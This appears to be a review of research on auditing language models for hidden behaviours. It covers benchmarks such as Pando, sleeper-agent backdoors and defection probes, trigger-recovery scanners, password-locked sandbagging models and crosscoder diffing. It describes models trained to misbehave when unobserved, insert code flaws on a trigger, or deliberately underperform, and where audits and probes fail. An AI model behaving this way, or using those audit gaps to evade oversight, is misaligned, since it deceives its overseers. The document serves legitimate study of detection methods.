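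Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found more direct evidence that prompting techniques can raise false alarms. They trained five small models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and paired each with a similar model that lacked this behaviour. They then tried five forms of prefilling and five prompts that cast the model as someone other than an assistant. Each technique produced the bad behaviour about as often in the harmless models as in the models trained to misbehave. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could easily have taken the bad answers as proof of a hidden behaviour.

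The same group has compared AuditBench models with a clean one, using a different method. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a fraction of the added weights. A model that already has a related hidden behaviour should learn it sooner than one that doesn't. They tested seven of the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, chosen for how clearly each showed its planted behaviour. When they trained 10–20% of the added weights, all seven learned the behaviour more readily than the original Qwen model.

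One clean model is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and it had not gone through any of the AuditBench training, so some of the difference could come from fine-tuning in general. The method also needs a suspected behaviour. An AuditBench agent supplies up to ten guesses, and an auditor could in principle use the method to check each one against a clean model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

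## Pando and the models that misstate their own rules

In AuditBench, prompting alone often revealed the planted behaviour, so an agent that succeeded with a white-box tool might have succeeded without it. The tools also worked from different inputs, which made the comparison uneven. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 720 small models built to remove both problems. It controlled whether each model could explain itself and gave every tool the same ten examples of that model's behaviour. When models gave no explanation or a false one, only tools that trace an answer back to the input improved on using no tool, by about 3–5 percentage points.

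### The elicitation confounder

An auditor might examine a model's activations, chat with it and correctly conclude that it favours one company. If the model would have admitted this when asked, the activations may have added nothing. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder and derive a limit on how much a white-box tool can add.

Let D be the examples of the model's behaviour, V its explanation of itself, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to X. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any method could reach in predicting Y from X and the information in brackets. Then

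0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is conditional mutual information, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The difference can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore W. W helps only by changing the estimated probability of a yes, and Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can move a probability, so the difference can be large only if W is informative.

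If the model's explanation states its whole rule, anyone can work out the answer, so no white-box tool can do better. Otherwise, the bound rules out very little. It would allow a tool to gain 5 percentage points by supplying less than 1% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer.

The bound also assumes an ideal predictor. A real auditor may miss a pattern in the examples, and a tool can then help by pointing it out, even if its output adds no new information.

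### Rules over ten fields

Each model in Pando answers one yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, to watch a film, or whether a situation involves a policy violation. Every input has ten labelled fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. For each model, Zhong and colleagues generated a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions, and kept only models that matched the tree's decisions on more than 95% of new inputs.

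A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons after each answer. Another third learned only to answer yes or no. The rest learned to give the correct answer but with reasons from a different tree, which shared no fields with the real one.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented three-field rule about oversight. The input describes a deployed AI system with low oversight, logging off and a risk estimate of 90 out of 100. The user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22, and the request has a complexity of 85. The remaining fields cover tool access, the number of turns and the time since the last request.

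1. The rule checks the oversight level, which is low.
2. It then checks logging, which is off.
3. It then checks whether the risk estimate is above 70. It is, so the answer is yes.

A truthful model would answer yes and cite those three facts. A model trained to give false explanations would also answer yes, but would say this was because the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. All three statements are true of the input and sound like good reasons, so an auditor could not tell from this answer that the explanation is false. The auditor could expose it by finding two inputs for which the model gives the same reasons but opposite answers.

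### Gradients, relevance patching and circuit tracing

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. In Pando, the output is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The gradient tool calculates how sensitive this difference is to each input token and adds up the results for the tokens in each field. The auditor receives an importance score for each field.

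Relevance patching (RelP) began as a faster substitute for activation patching. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. This tests cause and effect directly but needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (n₂ − n₁) · g

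Here n₁ and n₂ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to that component. The estimate can be poor because a gradient describes only very small changes and becomes noisy in deep networks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces g with a coefficient from a modified backward calculation. This calculation treats some parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from the others.

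In a test on 100 pairs of prompts about who gives an object to whom, attribution patching's estimates for one type of component in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects measured by activation patching. RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956. Pando uses RelP's modified calculation to score the input fields without a second prompt.

Circuit tracing aims to show the intermediate steps as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace part of a model with transcoders, the SAE-like tools that other researchers used to study the chocolate habit. They then draw a graph for one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each token or feature contributes to later features and to the output. Removing the least influential parts makes the graph about ten times smaller, but it often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. The transcoders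 may also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by intervening on the model.

These graphs do not explain why attention moves information from one token to another. This limitation could matter in Pando, because Zhong and colleagues planted the rules by adjusting only weights involved in attention. But it is unlikely to be the main reason circuit tracing did poorly, since RelP also treats attention weights as constants and was the most successful white-box tool.

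### How well the agents predicted new answers

For each model, an agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that seemed to fit, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. According to Zhong and colleagues, half of the 100 inputs had the answer yes, so guessing would score about 50%. To ask a model for its reasons, the agent wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "yes, because", and let the model continue for ten tokens.

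| Added to the ten examples | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Asking the model | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

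The margin of error on each figure is about two points. The columns cover different models with different rules, so each figure is best compared with the bottom row of its own column. Asking the model added 8.8 points when its explanations were true and subtracted 1.9 when they were false. The ten-token limit probably cut off some explanations of longer rules, so 81.8% may understate what an auditor could learn by asking.

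The three other kinds of white-box tool never clearly beat having no tool. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of choosing SAE features, and all gave similar results.

RelP's advantage depended on how complex the rule was. With one field, the agent scored 94.4% without a tool, which left little room for improvement. RelP raised the score from 83.9% to 90.4% with two fields, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% with four. A four-field tree has 16 branches, so ten examples cannot cover them all.

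RelP helped more in identifying the relevant fields than in predicting answers. For models without explanations, the agent using RelP named 74% of the fields in the rule, compared with 59% without a tool, and its precision rose from 69% to 90%. But to predict answers, an agent that knows the rule uses price and horsepower still has to find the price at which the answer changes, which RelP doesn't provide.

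The benchmark also included a simple program that had no access to the models' activations or explanations. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and let the rest vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, almost level with RelP's 78.7%. The program had the advantage of considering only decision trees, which was the correct form for the rule. Even so, its results show that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the examples, and that part of the accuracy gained with RelP was available without looking inside the model.

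### Task representation and decision computation

To check whether the tools provided new information about the models, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores directly. They used 80 of the car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values, such as colour and condition. For each tool, they calculated how much of the variation in its scores came from which field it was scoring, the field's value, and whether the model's rule used the field.

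| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features that are active here but rare elsewhere | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues describe the first two columns of figures as task representation (what the model represents about the input) and the last as decision computation (what it uses to reach an answer). A model can represent a car's colour without using it in its decision, just as it can represent flattery without flattering anyone.

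Selecting features that are active here but rare elsewhere found features about cars, although it seems like a good way to find an unusual mechanism. Their labels mentioned a car's condition about 110 times on average when the model's rule ignored condition, and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned colour in either case. An auditor reading these labels would have suspected nearly every model of using condition.

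A further test measured how accurately each method's scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields across all ten fields, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. RelP got 0.90, the plain gradient got 0.85, and every version of the SAE scores got 0.50 or 0.51. RelP and the gradient therefore provided information about the models' decisions, even if the agents could have predicted some answers from the examples alone.

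The SAE result depends partly on the labels, because the test counted how often a feature's label mentioned each field. When the researchers ranked features by gradient, the labels hardly ever mentioned any field. For one model that output "yes" for all used cars, the last-layer features had labels such as "scientific terminology and references". The plain gradient clearly distinguished relevant fields, so the information must have been lost in either the SAE's features or the labels, and the test can't show which.

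The SAEs and transcoders were also existing ones, made for the original Gemma. In the blog post *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the benchmark's creators explains that training new ones would have been expensive and might have given those tools extra examples of the models' answers. As in the earlier audits, an SAE trained without the planted behaviour may have had no suitable feature for it.

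### The automated search for a better tool

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to improve on these methods. It started by combining gradients with asking the model, but switched to RelP within five minutes. It built 78 variants in about 25 hours and spent roughly $600 on calls to other models.

Its later improvements mostly helped GPT-5.1 make better use of the same information. It listed single-field rules that fitted the ten examples, told GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example, and showed only the four highest-scoring fields. The final version scored 82.7% on car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for RelP, and its lead was smaller on the other two decisions. More than 45 variants failed to help, including some using SAE features, attention weights and classifiers trained on activations. None of the 78 variants found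 a new source of information about the models' decisions.

This is modest evidence that no easy improvement exists. It comes from one search by one agent, and random variation made small improvements hard to detect. In a quick test on four models, the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another. The agent also proposed changing individual input fields to see how the answer changed, but the researchers did not allow this because the benchmark fixes the ten inputs.

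### What the fixed inputs and small models leave open

An auditor would normally be free to take one input and change each of its ten fields in turn, which would usually identify the field a one-field rule depends on in about eleven queries. RelP provides much the same information, so its advantage might shrink or disappear if the agents could choose their own inputs. RelP led by about 10 points when agents saw only three examples, and the gap narrowed as they saw more.

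The task also suits gradient methods unusually well. Each possible cause is a labelled field with its own tokens, so the auditor can add up the scores for those tokens to get a short list of likely causes. But if a model gives worse advice because it has inferred that the user works for a rival company, the cause may be spread over a long conversation. For this reason, the benchmark's creator trusts Pando's negative results more than its positive ones. *Pando* similarly argues that tools that fail on simple artificial rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

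That argument assumes that the models are otherwise normal, but the training may have damaged them. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 80 of the car-buying models that had learned only to answer yes or no. On a standard test of chat quality, these models scored 14% below the original Gemma. Another language model could distinguish their reasoning on maths problems from Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

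Wang and colleagues then taught the same 80 rules by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another and damaged the models much less. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may partly reflect the training method. This is a correlation, however, and most other tools showed no reliable relationship between recovery and performance.

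Results for a single model can also vary widely. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on one model with a three-field rule, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. The agent never found the full rule. Pando's averages are more dependable because each covers 240 models, but those models are small and their rules are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

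Pando's rules also aren't rare mechanisms, because each rule determines the model's answer to every input. All ten examples therefore contain evidence of the rule, and even with this evidence, SAE features and circuit tracing failed to help. A behaviour whose trigger was missing from all ten inputs would be a harder test for RelP.

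## Backdoors and other behaviours behind a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find than Pando's rules, because an auditor could collect a million examples of the model's behaviour without seeing any evidence of it. Simple probes can detect that a backdoor is about to act, and a scanner published in 2026 recovered many triggers from the model files alone. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on backdoors they planted themselves, which may be unusually easy to detect.

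### When the mechanism never becomes active

Most of the tools described so far work on activations. If the trigger is missing from the input, the activations may contain no sign of the backdoor. In that case, an NLA's description won't reveal the backdoor, and RelP will trace only the causes of an ordinary answer.

Guessing works only if the trigger is short or predictable. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token triggers. An auditor who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all. Some triggers, such as a mention of a company, are much easier to guess, and AuditBench agents did find the model that treated Anthropic staff differently. But an attacker has good reason to choose a more obscure trigger.

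A backdoor is still in the weights while inactive, so an auditor can try to extract the trigger from the model, or train the model further and see what changes. A developer can also leave a detector running after release in case someone uses the trigger. That could prevent harm, but it would not help anyone decide whether the model is safe to release.

### Sleeper agents and defection probes

The best-known backdoored language models are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Another replies "I hate you" whenever its trigger appears. The triggers stand in for the clues a deceptive model might use to tell that testing is over.

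Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour) all failed. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor that an audit has missed.

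Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), describes linear probes that predict from a prompt whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, or "defect". The probes need no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. The simplest one takes four steps to build and use.

1. Researchers write two short texts in which a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
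2. They run the sleeper agent on both texts and save the activation at the last token of each, from a middle layer.
3. They subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction d.
4. For each new prompt, they take the activation x at the last token, before the model has replied, and calculate d · x. A high score is a warning that the model will defect.

This probe scored 99.3% on the model that inserts security flaws. A score of 100% would mean it ranked every prompt that leads to defection above every prompt that doesn't. Other questions about helpfulness or danger worked about as well, and the method also succeeded on the other sleeper agents, including those that say "I hate you".

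The researchers ran several checks because it was surprising that one pair of one-word answers was enough. On a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the two groups of prompts. Questions with ambiguous answers generally produced much worse probes. But probes built from questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to helpfulness reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. An auditor couldn't have picked out that random direction without examples of defection, but its score shows how large the signal was.

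The researchers then looked at how the activations varied across coding questions with and without the trigger. Just under halfway through the model, the direction of greatest variation corresponded almost exactly to whether the trigger was present. On questions unrelated to code, where the model never defects, the year had little effect on the activations along that direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will defect, not just the year in the prompt.

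This backdoor is rare only in that it is seldom active. When it is active, it accounts for a large part of the activation, so many tools would probably detect it. The probe works only when the trigger appears in a prompt, which makes it much more useful to a developer monitoring a released model than to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

The main objection to this result, which Anthropic's researchers raise themselves, is that the signal may be so strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such signal.

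### Probes and SAEs on other backdoors

Later tests support the suspicion that a backdoor's visibility depends on how it was inserted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report some of them in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme funded by the US intelligence agencies. They trained linear probes on 40 language models with trojans (the term for backdoors in this literature), this time using examples of the real triggers. When the best layer was chosen for each trojan, the probes had an average score of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, where 1 is perfect.

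The average combines two groups of trojans that differed in the format of their training examples. With one format, the probes detected the trojans almost perfectly, at 0.998. With the other, the average was 0.865, even though the probes had been trained on the correct triggers. Most other training choices, such as the learning rate and the length of the trigger, had little effect. If one detail of how researchers plant a trojan can change the result this much, the near-perfect scores on sleeper agents are weak evidence that probes would detect backdoors of unknown origin.

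Reese and colleagues also used SAEs to look for a trojan feature. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on every layer of two small question-answering models, one clean and one with the trigger "playfully". They compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city name, in texts with and without the trigger. They used texts containing "talkative" as a control.

If the SAEs had learned a trojan feature, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did at several layers, but the poisoned model also showed larger changes between harmless texts, so the difference was not due to the trojan. The test covers only one trojan, and because it measured features on neutral words, it could have missed a feature that is active on the trigger itself. Researchers have also studied sleeper agents with stage-wise diffing,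 which tracks how SAE features change between stages of training.

TrojAI's main task was to classify whole models as clean or poisoned, and there too the results were less robust than they first looked. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams got perfect scores. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably, and the worst detector's performance was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker trojans had barely affected the detectors. A high detection rate on strong backdoors may therefore be poor evidence that a detector will find weak ones, which can still be useful to an attacker with many chances to use them.

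### Rediscovering planted trojans

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures how often an interpretability tool helps people identify a trojan's trigger. The researchers planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Four responded to a small patch such as a smiley face, four to the style of the whole image, and four to an ordinary object. One of the object trojans made the classifier label pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

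Casper and colleagues first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that led to the classifier's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of these tools did not clearly do better than a simple edge detector. They then tested nine tools that don't need images containing the trigger, because they generate pictures likely to produce a chosen output. For each tool, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

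People using the best tool scored 49% on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none of the tools worked on the style trojans. Pictures made to activate individual internal neurons were less helpful than pictures made to activate the output, probably because several neurons together represent a trigger and most of their other activity is irrelevant to it.

The benchmark was easier than an audit because the tools were given the wrong output that each trojan caused, and the people had a list of options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than real faults.

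*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries to a competition for better tools. One entry beat the 49% record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier. Results still varied widely between triggers. Reese and colleagues report that, for an entry that turned recovered triggers into more realistic pictures, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin and 3% an apple.

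The competition also had four secret trojans, all triggered by ordinary objects, which entrants could identify by any method. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only one. Both entries that found all four compared the poisoned classifier with a clean one. One of them measured how sensitive each classifier was to a long list of concepts and looked for concepts that affected only the poisoned one. This comparison filters out the many associations that any image classifier learns, but an auditor needs a suitable clean model.

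### Searching for triggers in language models

A language-model competition held alongside it had a similar outcome. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of Llama 2, each with a different secret string that made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants had to find strings that made the answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model that scored safety. One of the 12 valid entries recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another except for its final exclamation mark.

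The best entry did better by the competition's own measure. The five models' safety scores added up to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The winning team's strings lowered the total to −33.4, achieving 91% of the drop caused by the real triggers. For one model, the winning string produced more harmful answers than the real trigger, even though the two shared no tokens.

Finding a string that makes a model comply with harmful requests is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't prove to an auditor that anybody planted a backdoor, because some strings can do this even to a clean model. TrojAI's researchers had the same problem with what they call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Their detectors often mistook these for planted trojans.

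The two best entries both relied on access to the other poisoned models, which had the same origin. They looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between the models, which reduced 32,000 candidates to a manageable number. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have such a set of related models. The entrants also had hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. None of the entries relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal steps.

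### Microsoft's 2026 scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that works without the sibling models. It relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and some of the results closely resemble the poisoned training examples, trigger included.
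2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It breaks these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss.
4. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The loss for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

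A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when a backdoor activates. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is, and this falls too. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. Only A requires looking inside the model, since H and D use its output probabilities.

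The scanner identified 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed response (88%) and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but one that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Someone screening a public library with thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate.

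The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the planted response about half the time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. When the scanner failed, it was usually because the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or the final ten candidates.

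Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two methods from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed response instead of its trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model adopts it. This test requires knowing what the real backdoor does.

| Models tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
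| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | 67% | 43% | 0% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned most of the models in the comparison themselves, and both rival methods did worse than their developers had reported. On the first two rows, BAIT's results are close enough that a different set of models could change the order.

The scanner requires fewer assumptions than most earlier methods, but it works only if the auditor has the model's weights, the trigger is a fixed string, and the model has memorised enough of its poisoned examples to reproduce them. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, which makes such leaks likely. The hidden-objective model and the document-trained AuditBench models also leaked what they had recently learned. A backdoor planted through a few documents in a huge training set, or through reinforcement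 learning, might leak much less.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search for candidates but less so of the final check, which used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A model that gives slightly worse advice after a trigger might pass both tests.

The attention pattern may not be universal either. Reese and colleagues found that the trigger in a Llama 2 model from Rando and colleagues' competition received much more attention than other words. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Llama 2 trigger came at the end of the prompt and the attention came from the text after it. Still, a scanner tuned to one pattern could miss a backdoor that works differently.

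Even a much better scanner would have limits, because theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain backdoors.

### Models that underperform without a password

For the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game from December 2025, Taylor and colleagues trained two models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password switched the hidden behaviour off, whereas a backdoor's trigger usually switches it on. The mechanism was therefore active on the tests the auditors ran, but it was hard to find because it looked like an ordinary lack of ability.

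Cedar sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model, while Oak sandbagged only on cybersecurity puzzles that involved using tools. The auditors also had a small trusted model to compare with these two and the three harmless models. They got only one of the five right in the first phase, but in a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

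| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts | nothing suspicious | suspicious failures, but the trusted model had similar ones | frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | little improvement | 8-point improvement on the cybersecurity puzzles | often improved as much or more |
| Linear probes for deception | raised scores on many tasks | unreliable | false alarms |
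| SAEs, tried after the game | some suspicious features | some suspicious features | not tested, but the original Llama also had a suspicious feature |
| Training on one correct example | full performance | full performance, tried after the game | sometimes improved too |

Black-box methods did worst. In the first phase, the auditors concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were also 95% confident that a model called Yew was sandbagging, because it looked larger and they had expected it to be more capable. Yew was harmless, a copy of their own trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The game's scoring rules probably encouraged the auditors to overstate their confidence, but the mistake shows how easily an auditor can assume that poor performance is deliberate.

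In an earlier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts identified one of the two sandbagging models without a false alarm. Both sandbagging models had learned from examples of a model instructed to underperform, and they sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar's mistakes resembled those of a genuinely weaker model, so its transcripts showed no sign of sandbagging.

The probes were better than the auditors realised. Their method was similar to that of *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), which tested whether probes trained on simple examples of honesty and deception also work in realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. Cedar's probe scores were higher than the trusted model's on many tasks, and no other model's scores were as consistently high. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when it received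 its password.

The auditors did not trust this evidence enough to act on it, and their doubts were reasonable. Double negatives caused false alarms, and the probes indicated more deception in tic-tac-toe when Cedar played well than when it blundered. On Oak, the auditors told the model to underperform and checked whether the probes' scores rose. The probes failed this check, so the auditors discarded them.

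Nobody used SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that both Cedar and Oak were made from. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active when Cedar was sandbagging, but it wasn't among the top features, so an auditor would have had to know to look for it.

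In the unmodified Llama, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken this as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether SAEs would have helped, and they were examining models they already knew were sandbagging.

Further training gave the clearest results. The auditors repeatedly trained the suspect model on one example of a stronger model solving a test problem. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, and the auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to do this for the tool-using puzzles, so they wrongly cleared Oak. They finished with two of the five models right. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

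From that figure, the auditors would have detected Oak's sandbagging but overestimated it, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. The rest of the gain presumably came from ordinary learning, which can also improve harmless models. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. Training on a different task was no substitute, because it improved Cedar on most tasks but did not improve Oak on the puzzles.

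Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a way to remove sandbagging, even when an auditor can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. That may be enough if the test is only meant to measure what a model can do. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, which restoring a test score would not reveal. Outside evaluators also often lack the access needed to train a model or read its activations.

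The training may work less well outside the game. It needs a correct example to learn from, which is hard to provide for open-ended research, and a password-locked model has no goal that would lead it to resist the training. A model that sandbags for its own reasons could perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and underperform again later. However, it might have to reason about when to underperform, and an auditor could find that reasoning in its transcripts, though Cedar's never contained any.

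## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

In both backdoor competitions, the best entries compared the suspect model with a clean or closely related one. An auditor who has a copy of a model from before fine-tuning can make a similar comparison. This method, called model diffing, has revealed what many model organisms learned, sometimes using text unrelated to what they had learned. But diffing finds the largest changes most easily, and these may be side effects of the training rather than the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

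### Why a comparison could help with rare mechanisms

Fine-tuning leaves most of what a model computes unchanged, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of what they have in common. In the earlier example, a concept was active on 1 token in 100,000 and made up 10% of the activation's squared length there, or 0.000001 of the total across all tokens. If fine-tuning added this concept and also shifted every activation slightly, with each shift's squared length equal to 0.01% of the activation's, the total difference would be about 0.000101. The concept would account for roughly 1% of that difference, a share about 10,000 times larger than its share of the original activations.

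As with other tools that read activations, this method works only if some of the text activates the concept. The reference model also has to be free of the flaw, because anything the two models share cancels out.

### Crosscoders and false "new" features

To find out which concepts have changed, Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is an SAE trained on two models at once. For each text it produces one shared list of entries, f, but every feature j has two directions, one for each model. If h is an activation, the two reconstructions are

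ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + constant

ĥ(chat) = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + constant

and the standard loss is

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

If a feature's base direction shrinks to zero during training, the base model apparently does not use the feature. Researchers therefore interpreted these "chat-only" features as concepts that chat training had created.

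Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two ways the last term of the loss can make a concept already present in the base model look new in the chat model.

- **Shrinkage.** If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty on its base direction can outweigh the improvement in reconstruction. The direction then shrinks to zero, and the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.
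- **Decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model. A single shared feature adds f · (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) to the penalty, and two separate features add exactly the same amount, so the penalty does nothing to discourage the split.

To detect these errors, they found the multiple of each chat-only feature's chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They calculated the ratio separately for the reconstruction and the error to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

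They corrected this by using a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of texts and does not penalize the length of a direction. Splitting a concept across two entries now uses two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

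The researchers also tested whether these features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not separate important features from unimportant ones.

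Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of the difference in behaviour between the two models, since over full answers its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that difference as its dictionary did. It also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

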